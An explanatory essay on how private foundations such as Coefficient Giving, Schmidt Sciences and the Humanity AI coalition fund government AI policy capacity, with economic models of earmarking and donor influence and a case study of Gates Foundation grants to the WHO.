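# Private foundations and government AI policy: who sets the agenda when donors pay for public capacity

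## How foundation money reaches governments, and why they take it

Private foundations fund a good deal of the work inside public bodies. They give grants to health agencies, send advisers to city halls and pay the salaries of specialists in national governments. Since about 2020, some donors have also funded offices that make policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Governments are short of people who understand the technology, and a few very large donors hold strong views about its dangers. Researchers have studied the practice for much longer in global health and local government, asking whether the money changes what a public body works on or lets it do more of what it had already planned.

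The IRS, the US tax authority, classifies charities as either public charities or private foundations. Public charities include churches, schools and hospitals, along with organisations that raise money from many sources. A private foundation typically has one major source of money, usually gifts from a single family or company, and mostly makes grants instead of running its own programmes. Some of the biggest donors in AI policy work through philanthropic funders, organisations that lack this legal form but still direct where a fortune goes.

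These donors pay for policy capacity, meaning the staff, expertise, data and time that a public body has for making and carrying out policy. Capacity can affect agenda setting, which means deciding which problems to work on, as distinct from what to do about them. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) points out that attention and resources are limited and that only some problems ever reach the agenda. An office that gains a biosecurity specialist will find biosecurity easier to work on than a subject nobody there understands. The textbook chapter *Agenda setting* (2023) describes an older view, in which governments survey problems rationally and take up the most important first, so that a health ministry would concentrate on the diseases that cause the most death and disability. If that were right, an extra analyst would only help the ministry get through its list faster.

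Donors can give core funding, which the receiving body may spend as it sees fit within its mandate, or earmarked funding, which it may spend only on purposes the donor names. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, calls both kinds vital to international bodies in *Use of the multilateral development system by DAC members*, because earmarked money lets them do things that core money alone would not cover. According to the OECD's *Funding to the multilateral development system*, the main donor countries earmarked 45% of what they gave to international bodies in 2024. Private donors, which include companies and non-profits as well as foundations, supplied only 9% of the money for the United Nations' development work that year, down from 13% in 2014. Foundations therefore account for only a small part of whatever influence earmarking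 has on the agenda of the UN system as a whole, though their part may be much larger in a single agency.

In its *Multilateral development finance brief 2020* (2020), the OECD drew on its own analysis and interviews with UN partners and found that bodies with a high share of earmarked money appeared more exposed to the influence of individual donors. It also warned that core money ends up supporting projects that a donor has in effect contracted out, which amounts to a hidden subsidy.

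The worrying case is agenda capture, in which a public body works on a funder's priorities instead of those it would have chosen if the same money had come without conditions. An agency that takes a grant for malaria has not had its agenda captured if it would have spent an unconditional gift of the same size on malaria too.

### Five channels

The simplest route is a direct grant to the public body, such as the Gates Foundation's grants to the World Health Organization (WHO). A grant agreement normally states a purpose, so an outsider who obtains it can see what the donor asked for.

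A donor can also pay for a person. A placed fellow works in a government office while an outside organisation pays the salary, which is how the Horizon fellowship supplies AI specialists to Washington. The donor chooses who gets a fellowship and which offices may host one, but much then depends on the fellow. Stanford HAI's *AI, Ethics, and Public Service* (2023) describes the work of graduate students whom the university institute matched with summer jobs in Washington. Avi Gupta went to the White House budget office to work on guidance for agencies that use AI, and ended up helping to draft the president's October 2023 executive order on AI, because generative AI had become a priority and Gupta's small team knew the subject. Liana Keesing joined the staff of a Senate committee and on the first day proposed a hearing on how the government buys AI, and the committee agreed. These are the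 programme's own success stories, and the committee already held regular AI hearings and could have refused. Even so, Keesing's proposal was agenda setting in the strict sense, because it led to the hearing.

A pooled fund combines money from several donors and distributes it under common rules. It brings donors' money into government when a public body runs it, as the UK's AI Security Institute does with the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping AI systems under control. No single donor can easily control such a fund's daily decisions, but all of them agreed to its subject when they contributed.

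Foundations can give governments free technical help instead of money. Bloomberg Philanthropies, for example, provides city governments with coaching and data expertise. A city can decline the help, but the donor decides what to offer. The help need not appear in the city's budget.

The most indirect channel is a separate charity that raises money for a public body. Congress has authorised independent foundations to support four parts of the federal government, including the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, according to the *EPIC Act one pager* from Senator Coons's office. The best-known example is the CDC Foundation, which raises private money for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In April 2025 four senators introduced the *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act* (2025) to create a similar foundation for the National Institute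 of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the main US civilian office for testing advanced AI models.

Part of the case for that bill is about AI. *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy group, argues that such a foundation would give the agency flexible money and a quicker way to respond. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants it to host a technical fellowship and a benefits programme that would draw top scientists to NIST. Funding channels can therefore be combined. A donor could give to the NIST foundation, which would pay for a fellow working inside the agency, two steps removed from the donor.

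### Why governments accept

Governments take foundation money mostly because they struggle to hire AI experts. The General Schedule, the pay scale for most white-collar US federal staff, was capped at $195,200 a year in 2025, and leading AI companies pay experienced researchers far more. Federal hiring is also slow. An executive order of January 2025 aimed only to bring the time to fill a post below 80 days. Stanford HAI reported in 2023 that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in North America went into government work.

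The shortage had not eased by mid-2026, when the White House gave agencies new duties on AI security. Horizon, the organisation behind the fellowship, reviewed the offices responsible in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian federal networks, received several central tasks after losing about a third of its staff in a year, and was on its third acting director. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which reportedly led much of the drafting of the executive order, has a few dozen staff and had just lost some of those who worked on AI. Horizon announced a new fellowship in the same post, so it had a strong incentive to stress the "urgent shortage" the fellowship was meant to fill. Losing a third of an agency's staff is serious regardless, but the figure measures general capacity, not the number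 of vacant AI posts.

Tight budgets also encourage agencies to accept donor-funded staff. FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, reported that NIST's funding was cut by roughly 12% in fiscal year 2024, to $1.46 billion. An agency can take on a specialist paid by a donor without a new appropriation from Congress, which is a strong argument for the head of a small office with a new mandate and positions to fill.

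Governments can also recruit the same people themselves. In 2025 the US Office of Personnel Management launched Tech Force, a programme that places technologists in federal agencies for limited tours. The White House has since told the office to expand cybersecurity hiring through the programme and to build a reserve of vetted outside AI experts. A manager can choose between such a scheme's recruits and a donor-funded fellow only if the scheme has someone to send; otherwise, turning down the fellow may leave the post unfilled.

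### Who pays for AI policy capacity

Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Its main partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has helped the couple give away more than $4 billion across all causes. It is separate from Good Ventures and became an independent organization in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), the charity evaluator that helped start it.

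Coefficient Giving is open about wanting to affect policy. When it was called Open Philanthropy, it wrote in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* that part of its purpose was to make companies and governments more likely to implement good governance ideas. Its *Navigating Transformative AI* gives the overall aim as reducing the risk of global catastrophe from misuse, accidents or loss of control, and counts more than 570 grants. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, sets the clearest limits on what it funds. The request invited work in six areas, from technical standards and law to policy proposals detailed enough for officials to carry out, and offered money for training to help people in government understand the risks. It excluded governance work without major relevance to catastrophic risk.

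In the same call, Coefficient Giving set a higher bar for unrestricted grants than for project grants, and it expected organisations with unrestricted grants to stick closely to the kind of work that had already succeeded. Core funding of this sort lets recipients decide how to spend the money, but the donor has first picked recipients whose choices it can predict.

It has also recently relied less on applications. In a 2026 recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a staff member described a shift towards identifying a gap, finding a founder and helping to build a new organisation to fill it. According to the post, Good Ventures was expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026. That is more than two-thirds of NIST's entire 2024 budget, though the comparison is only of scale, since the money goes largely to researchers and non-profits.

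Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt founded Schmidt Futures in 2017 to fund research and networks of talented people. Schmidt Sciences later grew out of its scientific work. The 2026 Schmidt Sciences call for research on trustworthy AI covers technical questions, such as why models learn goals that fail under pressure and how people can oversee systems more capable than themselves. This research could affect policy indirectly, if government testers later use its methods.

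A third group of foundations has different concerns. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and the Omidyar Network, launched a coalition called Humanity AI, which Omidyar Network (2025) announced it would chair jointly with MacArthur. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists five priorities: democracy, education, culture, work and security. The title of The Chronicle of Philanthropy's report, *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025), is a fair summary of the coalition's purpose. The coalition also has a pooled fund, but a charity manages it, so it is not the kind of channel into government described above.

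| Funder | Scale | What it says it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, with Good Ventures | About $1 billion in AI grants expected in 2026 | Policies, laws and standards that lower the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI |
| Schmidt Sciences and Schmidt Futures | Research grants from under $1 million to more than $5 million | Science that makes the risks of advanced AI easier to understand, predict and control |
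| Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar and seven others | $500 million over five years | A public say in how AI develops, and less power for a handful of companies |

The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023) found that donors with technology money tended to stress AI's benefits, while older foundations stressed its harms, with Moskovitz and Tuna among the exceptions. For a public body, it is now more useful to divide funders by the kinds of harm they focus on. When MacArthur and its partners write about security, their examples are driverless cars and automated decisions on credit and lending. Coefficient Giving's examples are deliberate misuse and the loss of control over powerful systems. An AI office with money for five more people would hire different ones depending on which of these harms it had in mind.

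### Foundations and companies

Companies also support governments directly. Unlike foundations, AI companies have products for the government to approve or buy. When an AI company gives a government testing office early access to a model under a voluntary agreement, it is helping the office that tests its own product. Evidence about foundations therefore does not apply to companies without further argument.

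A foundation can be legally separate from the AI industry and still depend on it for money. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a projection by Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, that AI wealth could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection depends on Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers, completing their planned stock-market listings. If some of that money goes to public offices that oversee AI companies, the amount donors can give will depend on the share prices of the companies those offices oversee.

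### The comparison that matters

Coefficient Giving justifies its work partly by arguing that governments leave gaps because they focus on their own voters and underfund research whose benefits spread widely. By that argument, grants are meant to change what governments work on, and a donor who pays for something an agency would have done anyway has wasted the money. Whether such a change amounts to capture is a separate question.

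Suppose a government AI office has forty staff and a donor offers to pay for five more, on condition that they test whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. A year later the office is doing more work on biological weapons. Any earmarked grant spent as agreed will produce that result, so a before-and-after comparison is weak evidence of capture. The better comparison is with what the office would have done if it had received the same money without the condition. It might have hired the same five people for the same work, or it might have assigned them to automated lending or a backlog of complaints that no donor wants to fund. Researchers can't observe that alternative, so they have to infer it from budgets, from similar bodies that took no money, or from the recollections of people involved in the decisions.

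## What theory predicts about donor influence

Economists call money fungible when a recipient can respond to an earmark by moving its own funds. *What Does Aid to Africa Finance?* (Devarajan, Rajkumar and Swaroop, 1999) introduces the idea with a 1947 remark by a World Bank economist that when the Bank believed it was paying for a power station, it was really paying for a brothel. The borrower would have built the power station anyway, so the loan freed its own money for something else. A body that can move enough of its own money can therefore undo a donor's condition, which is frustrating for donors but reassuring for anyone worried about agenda capture.

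### Earmarking and offsetting

Take a public body with core money C that wants to spend a share s of everything it has on topic A. A donor gives it a further sum E, for A alone. If E had come without conditions, the body would have spent s(C + E) on A. It can still reach that figure by adding s(C + E) − E of its own money to the donor's. But it cannot add less than zero, because it may not spend the donor's money on anything else. So it gets the split it wanted only if

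E ≤ s(C + E), which rearranges to E ≤ sC/(1 − s).

In words, the earmark makes no difference until it exceeds the share of the total budget that the body wanted to spend on A anyway. Let C be 100. A body that wants to spend half its money on A (s = 0.5) has a threshold of 50/0.5 = 100, so a donor would have to double its budget before the condition had any effect. For a body that wants to spend a fifth on A (s = 0.2), the threshold is 20/0.8 = 25. The second body would respond to gifts of different sizes like this:

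| Donor's gift for A | Body's own money on A | Total on A | Total on everything else | Total on A if the gift had no conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| 10 | 12 | 22 | 88 | 22 |
| 25 | 0 | 25 | 100 | 25 |
| 40 | 0 | 40 | 100 | 28 |

A gift of 40 restricted to A doubles spending on A from 20 to 40. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole increase of 20 to the donor, but the body would have spent 28 on A if the gift had been unrestricted, so the distortion is 12. A gift of 10 causes no distortion, even though an auditor could trace all of it to A.

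The threshold also depends on how narrowly the donor defines the topic. Suppose an AI office wants to spend 20% of its total budget on testing models for all kinds of danger, including 2% on testing for biological weapons risks. An earmark for testing has no effect until it passes 25% of the office's other funds, while one for biological weapons risks starts to distort the office's choices at about 2%. Reinsberg makes a similar distinction for international bodies in *Does bilateral aid work better through multilateral channels?* Strict earmarks can severely limit what an organisation may decide, while soft ones, such as contributions to a fund with several donors, leave it more room.

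This assumes that the body can take its own money out of A. To keep its preferred split, it must withdraw 1 − s of every donated dollar, which is 80 cents when s is 0.2. If 15 of the 20 it spends on A is committed to permanent staff and long contracts, it can move only 5, and the threshold falls from 25 to 5/0.8, or 6.25. If it can move nothing, any earmark changes the split. WHO faces this problem in practice. It uses its flexible money to fill the gaps that earmarks leave, and reports that it has too little.

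A donor can also require the body to match each donated dollar with one of its own. A then receives at least 2E, and the threshold drops to sC/(2 − s), or about 11 in the example. Matched gifts above 20 reduce spending on other subjects. A gift of 25 with a full match puts 50 into A and leaves 75 for everything else, which had 80 before the gift. An earmark without a match can't reduce other spending in this model, because the body never has to add to it. The hidden subsidy from core money that the OECD described works like a small matching requirement.

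Economists who study transfers between levels of government have reached a similar view of grant conditions. Bird and Smart (2009), in *Earmarked Grants and Accountability in Government*, report a general belief that conditions either have little effect because recipients offset them or do harm because matching distorts local priorities. This belief makes an exception for local services that also benefit people elsewhere.

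Recipients may also hold back from offsetting because they fear that diverting earmarked aid will reduce their future aid. Devarajan and colleagues add this penalty to their model. Suppose a government has 100 in revenue and wants to spend 20 on education, while a donor wants it to spend 40 and gives 20 to close the gap. With no penalty, the government treats the gift as ordinary revenue and spends 24 on education. If each diverted dollar costs it 25 cents in future aid, it spends about 29. At 50 cents or more, it spends the full 40. A donor who watches closely and gives every year can therefore get the spending it wants with a grant well below the threshold.

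The evidence from foreign aid is mixed. Devarajan and colleagues cite earlier work that found complete offsetting in the Dominican Republic, partial offsetting in Sri Lanka and none in Indonesia. Marshall, Saunoris and Woodbury (2021), in *The Flypaper Sticks Even When Aid Travels Overseas*, found that aid raised recipients' total public spending by more than the extra income alone would explain, a pattern economists call the flypaper effect. This result provides little evidence about how governments divide their spending between subjects.

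Part of the disagreement is about accounting, which matters for donor-paid staff. Van de Sijpe (2013), in *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?*, separated aid that passes through a government's budget from aid that does not, such as training and consultants that the donor pays for directly. If a government offsets nothing, a dollar of on-budget aid raises its recorded spending by a dollar, while off-budget aid leaves recorded spending unchanged. A researcher who combines the two will mistake that lack of change for offsetting. Van de Sijpe found that technical help in health and education displaced little or none of the government's own spending. Critics have called that conclusion overstated, but the accounting point holds for a placed fellow, whose salary never enters the host's accounts. If the host office offsets nothing, its recorded AI budget will stay flat after the fellow arrives.

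Offsetting can be a sensible response. *Should we worry about fungibility of health aid?*, an essay on the development blog owen.org, points out that donor fashions change. When donors give more to health and less to infrastructure, a government that shifts its own budget the other way is protecting its plans.

Unconditional money is also a problematic comparison, because the donor may never have been willing to give any. Reinsberg makes this objection to research on earmarked aid. Most of that research treats unrestricted contributions as the natural alternative, even though many governments take earmarked money from budgets they would otherwise spend themselves. An AI office may likewise have to choose between a biosecurity specialist and nobody. In the example, a gift of 40 leaves every other subject better off than no gift would, but it still counts as capture because the definition measures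 whose priorities the extra money serves, not whether the office should have accepted it.

### Help for people who already agree

Offsetting models describe what a donor can do about a recipient's wishes, assuming those wishes are fixed. A theory from the study of lobbying makes the same assumption and predicts that outsiders can have plenty of influence by helping people do what they already want.

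In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) argue that lobbyists help legislators who already agree with them do more on causes they share, without having to bribe or persuade them. Legislators care about more issues than they have time for, while lobbyists specialise and can supply research, draft amendments and political intelligence. This would explain why lobbyists in Washington spend most of their time with allies, which makes little sense if their job is to buy votes or change minds. The evidence for vote-buying was also odd. By one careful estimate, farm groups won votes on the 1985 farm bill with an extra $180 in campaign contributions, an implausibly low price.

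The same reasoning applies to a small government office. Suppose an office has 6,000 staff hours a year, about three people's work, and spends 300 of them, or 5%, on AI. A foundation then pays for one placed fellow, who adds 2,000 hours of work on AI. The office now spends 2,300 of its 8,000 hours, or 29%, on AI, even though nobody there has changed their opinions.

The office could not fully offset this by moving its permanent staff to other work. By the formula above, an office that wants to spend 5% of its time on AI has a threshold of about 316 hours, and the fellow brings more than six times that. Even if the permanent staff stopped working on AI, it would still take up 25% of the office's time. If the 2,000 hours had been unrestricted, an office with the same preferences would have spent only 400 hours in total on AI. A large foundation can therefore direct a quarter of a small office's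 working time by paying a single salary, which is a trivial sum for the foundation.

A fellow also takes up other people's time, because others have to supervise the work, get it in front of decision-makers and act on it. Hall and Deardorff think lobbying usually resembles a matching grant because it also requires the legislator's own effort, as only the legislator has a vote, a network of colleagues and a formal role in making law. If supporting the fellow takes another 200 hours of colleagues' time away from other subjects, AI's share rises to 31%.

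In their appendix's model, help that requires nothing in return adds to work on the target issue only in proportion to the share of time the issue already had. If an office gives AI 5% of its time, a small amount of such help adds three minutes of AI work per donated hour, because staff shift the rest of the time saved to other things. With a matching grant, the gain per donated hour is 0.05 + 0.95σ hours, if an hour of work is equally productive on every subject. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily the office trades progress on one subject for progress on another. The gain is a full hour if σ is 1 and a little over half an hour if σ is 0.5.

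The theory predicts that lobbyists will concentrate on their strongest allies and, among equally committed allies, on the most productive, such as committee leaders with professional staff and control of the schedule. They should mostly leave opponents and undecided legislators alone. Groups with no votes or campaign money to offer should still gain access if they offer useful work. If foundations behave the same way, they will place fellows in offices that already have an interest in AI and the power to act on it. Hall and Miler (2008) extended the theory to the oversight of agencies, where lobbyists help legislators intervene on matters that officials might prefer to avoid. A fellow on a congressional committee could in this way also affect what an agency works on.

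I have so far described the 5% as the office's preference, but it may only reflect a failure to hire, which would make the jump to 29% less worrying. An office that wanted to spend a quarter of its time on AI but could not find the people would have used unrestricted money for much the same purpose, so the fellow would be filling a gap the office had already identified. Its earlier job advertisements would help show which it was. So would its behaviour after the fellowship ends, since an office that pays for the post itself presumably wanted it.

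The assumption of fixed opinions is weaker for a new subject. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists will try to persuade when a legislator has only weak preferences, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt. Many officials have weak preferences about AI. An official who depends on one specialist to explain which dangers are serious may adopt that specialist's priorities, in which case the help has changed the official's opinions as well as their workload. Hall and Deardorff call research on how lobbyists frame issues promising, but say it does not yet yield clear predictions.

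Their account also explains why it is so hard to identify who loses out. When staff drop something to work with a helpful outsider, it is an item far down a long list that they may never have reached anyway, and nobody knows what it was. Hall and Deardorff conclude that this can make representation less equal without any legislator behaving badly, which matters for whether the practice is legitimate.

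### Keeping matters off the table

Some of a donor's influence may be hard to trace because it consists of work that an office never proposes. In the 1950s and early 1960s, sociologists who studied power in American towns kept finding that a few people held it, while political scientists kept finding that it was widely spread. Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, argued that the political scientists had looked only at open decisions, and that people also have power when they can confine public debate to questions that are harmless to them. Their example was a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing when the moment comes.

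Recipients who hope for renewal are in much the same position. Suppose a foundation gives an AI office $2 million to study catastrophic misuse. A manager there considers a small project on a subject the foundation has publicly called a distraction, and guesses that it would lower the chance of renewal by ten percentage points. The expected cost is $200,000, perhaps more than the project is worth to the office, so the manager drops the idea. The foundation made no threat, may not have minded the project, and will never find out about it. The penalty is the same as in Devarajan and colleagues' model, except that the recipient imposes it on itself.

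Hope of renewal can also lead staff to propose work they think the donor will like, and over time these proposals can change an agenda considerably. Reinsberg describes international bodies in which earmarked funding encourages staff to put fundraising ahead of their programmes and to accept short projects that fit poorly with the core mandate.

Self-censorship should be strongest where one donor supplies much of the budget and the grant is about to run out. Long grants and several donors with different views should weaken it. These predictions are useful because the basic claim is hard to test. If an office has never studied automated lending, its staff may be afraid of the funder, or they may not care about the subject. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, complained that Bachrach and Baratz's approach does not help empirical analysis and draws researchers into the minutiae of political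 action. The complaint is fair when silence is the only evidence, but weaker when a former employee can produce the abandoned proposal or when several similar offices without the donor took up the same subject.

### Agreement that was there from the start

Hall and Deardorff's theory predicts that a sensible foundation will look for recipients who already share its views. Because of this selection effect, the offices it funds could agree with it about AI far more often than other offices do, even if the money changed no one's mind.

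Imagine 100 government offices, 20 of which think catastrophe is the most important risk from AI. A foundation that shares this view funds ten of those 20. In a survey a year later, all ten funded offices agree with the foundation, compared with ten of the 90 unfunded ones, or 11%. The gap is 89 percentage points, even though no grant has changed anybody's opinion. Coefficient Giving prefers to give unrestricted money to organisations whose work it can already predict, which would create a similar gap between its grantees and other organisations.

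A foundation can still shift the agenda by choosing which offices to fund. Suppose each of the 100 offices has ten staff, and the 20 offices concerned about catastrophe each assign five people to it. That makes 100 people out of 1,000, or 10%. If the foundation pays for five more in each of the ten offices it chose, and nobody offsets the gift, the number rises to 150 out of 1,050, or 14%. The share grows because the foundation chose which existing views to strengthen. The other 90 offices, including the ten that share its view, have the same staff as before.

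Donor governments decide which parts of an international body's work will grow when they choose which projects to fund. Global Observatory's *Beyond Trump* (2026) describes far-right governments that fund projects which suit their own aims and also fit the mandate of the organisation carrying them out. Finland's government pays for reproductive health work partly to curb population growth, and Italy's has put more money into protecting migrants in camps run by the International Organization for Migration, the UN's migration agency. The organisations can continue work they already consider theirs without adopting the donors' reasons for funding it.

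To show that money changed a recipient's views, a researcher needs evidence that the donor's choice of like-minded recipients cannot easily explain. A record of the recipient's views before the grant would help, as would a comparison with applicants who narrowly missed out, since the donor liked them almost as much. A change in the donor's own priorities is better evidence still. If a foundation shifts its focus from one danger to another and offices it chose years earlier do the same, their original agreement can't explain the shift, though both may be reacting to the same news.

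### Telling the theories apart

Nearly every theory here is consistent with an office doing more AI work after a fellow arrives, and several of them can be true of the same grant. An office might already share its funder's goals, move some of its own resources to other work once the grant arrives, and avoid one subject the funder dislikes. The most useful evidence would look different if a particular theory were wrong.

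| Theory | What it predicts | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Offsetting | Small earmarks change little, because the body moves its own money. Large or narrow earmarks change the split, especially where core money is tied up or the donor demands a match. | Budgets that separate core from earmarked money by subject, over several years; staff hours where the donor pays salaries directly |
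| Subsidy | Help goes to active and powerful allies, who then do more on the shared subject. Their opinions stay the same. | Records of where donors place people; time use before and after; unfilled vacancies; whether the host later pays for the post |
| Agenda power and self-censorship | Recipients avoid subjects that might upset the donor, most of all when they depend on one donor and renewal is near. | Abandoned proposals; interviews with former staff; subjects that similar bodies without the donor take up |
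| Selection | Recipients agree with the donor before any money arrives. Favoured offices grow, so the overall agenda can shift anyway. | Views recorded before the grant; applicants who narrowly missed out; what recipients do when the donor's priorities change |

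## Where the Gates Foundation's money to the WHO went

The Gates Foundation lists its grants online and WHO publishes its accounts, so researchers can compare what the foundation paid for with what WHO did with the money it controlled itself. This makes it a good case for checking whether a public body can offset a donor's earmarks.

### Fees and gifts

WHO has two main kinds of income. An assessed contribution is the membership fee that each state owes, based mainly on the size of its economy and population, and WHO can spend it on anything within its mandate. A voluntary contribution is whatever a state, foundation or company gives on top, usually for a purpose the donor names. WHO budgets two years at a time. For 2022–23 the United States owed $219.3 million in fees and Belize owed $9,970, according to Iwunna, Kennedy and Harmer (2023), in *Flexibly funding WHO?*

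Fees supplied three-quarters of WHO's revenue in the 1970s. In the early 1980s its member states stopped raising them faster than inflation, and in 1993 they dropped the adjustment for inflation as well. Some states did not pay even the frozen amounts. The United States in particular withheld money, which most observers took as a protest against WHO's list of essential medicines, as Clinton and Sridhar (2017) explain in *Who pays for cooperation in global health?*

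By the early 1990s, voluntary contributions to the WHO had overtaken membership fees. Critics were complaining by 1994 that "WHO's priorities now reflect donors' preferences", as M'ikanatha and Welliver (2021) recount in *Strengthening the WHO in the pandemic era*. Donors preferred to fund free-standing programmes, each with a management committee on which they had seats. The Gates Foundation, founded in 2000, joined a system that governments had already built.

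Iwunna and colleagues compiled data from WHO's financial reports for 2010 to 2021. Voluntary contributions rose from 75% of the programme budget in 2010–11 to 88% in 2020–21. The pandemic explains some of the increase. WHO received about $2.2 billion more than its approved budget in 2020–21, and none of the extra went to its base programmes, which cover its general health priorities. The researchers also sorted the voluntary contributions by how freely WHO could use them.

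| Voluntary contributions, US$ million | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Specified (for projects and programmes the donor names) | 2,649 | 6,224 |
| Thematic (for a broad subject, such as universal health coverage) | 14 | 480 |
| Core (for the programme budget as a whole) | 235 | 285 |

Thematic gifts grew fastest, but specified gifts only fell from 91% of voluntary money at the start of the period to 89% at the end. The comparison is approximate because WHO changed its categories in between. Most of the specified gifts came from governments, which gave more voluntary money than any other type of donor throughout the decade. The share from philanthropies fell from 24% in 2016 to 17% in 2020.

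Clinton and Sridhar compared WHO's finances with those of the World Bank and two newer bodies, the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poor countries. They report that donors earmarked 93% of the voluntary money in WHO's 2014–15 budget, and conclude that "a direct link exists between financial contributions and WHO focus". As a statement about spending, this is true almost by definition, and it does not show what WHO would have done with unconditional money. Clinton and Sridhar also concede that tighter control may have led donors to give money that would not otherwise have gone to global health.

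### Which diseases each kind of money paid for

In *WHO's budgetary allocations and burden of disease*, Stuckler, King and colleagues (2008) examined whether WHO budgeted according to need. They matched its budget lines to infectious diseases, non-communicable diseases such as cancer and diabetes, and injuries, then compared the budgets with deaths and with disability-adjusted life years, which combine the years people lose to early death and to disability.

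In 2006–07 WHO allocated 87% of its budget to infectious disease, 12% to non-communicable disease and less than 1% to injuries, although non-communicable disease caused more than half of the world's deaths. Infections caused nearly three-quarters of deaths in Africa, while non-communicable diseases caused about the same proportion in the Western Pacific. WHO divided its money in almost the same way in both regions, so something other than local need determined the split.

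Part of the explanation was who controlled the money. Member states jointly decide how to spend the regular budget, which comes from fees, and they gave 61% of it to infectious disease and 38% to non-communicable disease. Donors directed 91% of the extra-budgetary money to infectious disease and 8% to non-communicable disease. The difference was especially large for vaccines. Stuckler and colleagues found $14.3 million for immunisation and vaccine development in the regular budget and $512.4 million in extra-budgetary funds, roughly 36 times as much.

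The categories are rough. About a third of the budget had no specific disease attached, and the researchers assumed it was divided like the rest, though other assumptions gave the same overall pattern. Their infectious group also includes maternal, newborn and nutritional conditions, which account for about a fifth of it. A more serious problem is that there are good reasons to spend money on a disease besides its current burden. SARS, for example, had no burden at the time, but it would have been foolish to stop monitoring for it.

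These results also show very little about foundations in particular, because governments and UN bodies made much the same choice. Foundations, including Gates and Rotary International, supplied about 15% of extra-budgetary money in 2006–07. Even if all of that money went to infectious disease, the other donors must have put at least 89% of their own money there to produce the overall figure of 91%.

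### What 640 grants paid for

Kennedy and Thakrar examined every grant to the WHO listed on the Gates Foundation's website from 2000 to 2024 and recorded the disease, health issue and activity each one funded. In results published in October 2025, they counted 640 grants worth $5.5 billion, or 6.4% of everything the foundation gave in that period, according to *World Health Organization's priorities shaped by its reliance on grants*, a summary by BMJ Group, the journal's publisher. The table combines figures from that summary with those in *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues*, an article from CIDRAP's news service at the University of Minnesota. The categories overlap because a polio vaccine grant, for example, counts under polio, vaccines and infectious disease.

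| Purpose | US$ million | Share of all Gates grants to WHO |
|---|---|---|
| All infectious disease | 4,500 | 82% |
| Polio | 3,200 | 58% |
| Vaccine programmes and related projects | 2,900 | 53% |
| Mosquito-borne disease, mostly malaria | 296.9 | 5.4% |
| Sexually transmitted infections, mostly HIV | 240.2 | 4.4% |
| Nutrition | 70.7 | 1.3% |
| Cervical cancer, mainly vaccines against the virus that causes it | 58.5 | 1.1% |
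| Smoking | 51.8 | 0.9% |
| Strengthening health systems | 37.4 | 0.7% |
| Water and sanitation | 11.8 | 0.2% |

Polio accounts for much of the imbalance, having received more than ten times as much as malaria and other mosquito-borne diseases, which do far more harm worldwide. Of the $2.3 billion that did not go to polio, about 57% went to other infections. Member states gave a larger share, 61%, to infectious disease in the regular budget of 2006–07, although the two studies define their categories differently.

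Kennedy and Thakrar classify less than 1% of the Gates Foundation's grants to the WHO as spending on non-communicable disease, which causes 74% of deaths worldwide. That share depends on how they coded the grants. Cervical cancer alone received more than 1%, so they must have counted most of that money as spending on infection or vaccines. Counting it as spending on non-communicable disease would roughly double the share, but it would still be tiny.

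The foundation's grants to WHO paid for much the same kind of work as its other grants. *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships* reports that more than 97% of the foundation's global health money went to infectious disease. WHO may have wanted to do this work, but the grant records cannot settle that because they omit work that WHO never proposed and proposals that the foundation turned down.

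Kennedy and Thakrar are concerned about subjects that no large donor favours, each of which becomes a "pocket of poverty" in WHO's budget. They do not object to specialisation as such. If other funders pay to strengthen health systems, it does not matter that the foundation gives little for this purpose. To find the pockets of poverty, a researcher needs to see the whole budget, including how WHO spends its flexible money.

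### Could WHO rebalance?

When many donors earmark their money, WHO can keep its preferred split of spending between subjects only if no subject receives more earmarked money than WHO would have spent on it anyway. WHO can use flexible money to fill the gaps donors leave, but it cannot move the excess out of a subject they have overfunded.

In 2020–21 the WHO received $8.0 billion. About 16% of that came from fees (about $957 million) and core gifts ($285 million), and a further 6% was thematic and partly flexible. If donors neglect several large subjects, the 16% has to cover all of them.

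Figures from Stuckler and colleagues show how tight this limit is. Member states gave 38% of the regular budget to non-communicable disease, but they could not have used that budget to raise its share of WHO's total spending to 38%. Donors supplied at least three-quarters of WHO's money and gave 8% of that to non-communicable disease, or 6% of the total. If WHO had also spent its entire regular budget on non-communicable disease, leaving nothing for malaria, maternal health or its own administration, the share would have reached only about 31%. With the 2020–21 balance of fees and voluntary money and the same donor preferences, it would have reached about 19%.

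WHO could not have moved that much in practice. Iwunna and colleagues write that fees pay for nearly all staff costs in the base programmes, because voluntary money is too unpredictable to support permanent posts. Earmarks also create extra work. WHO signed 1,300 separate agreements for voluntary contributions in 2021, and its staff spend more and more time dealing with donors.

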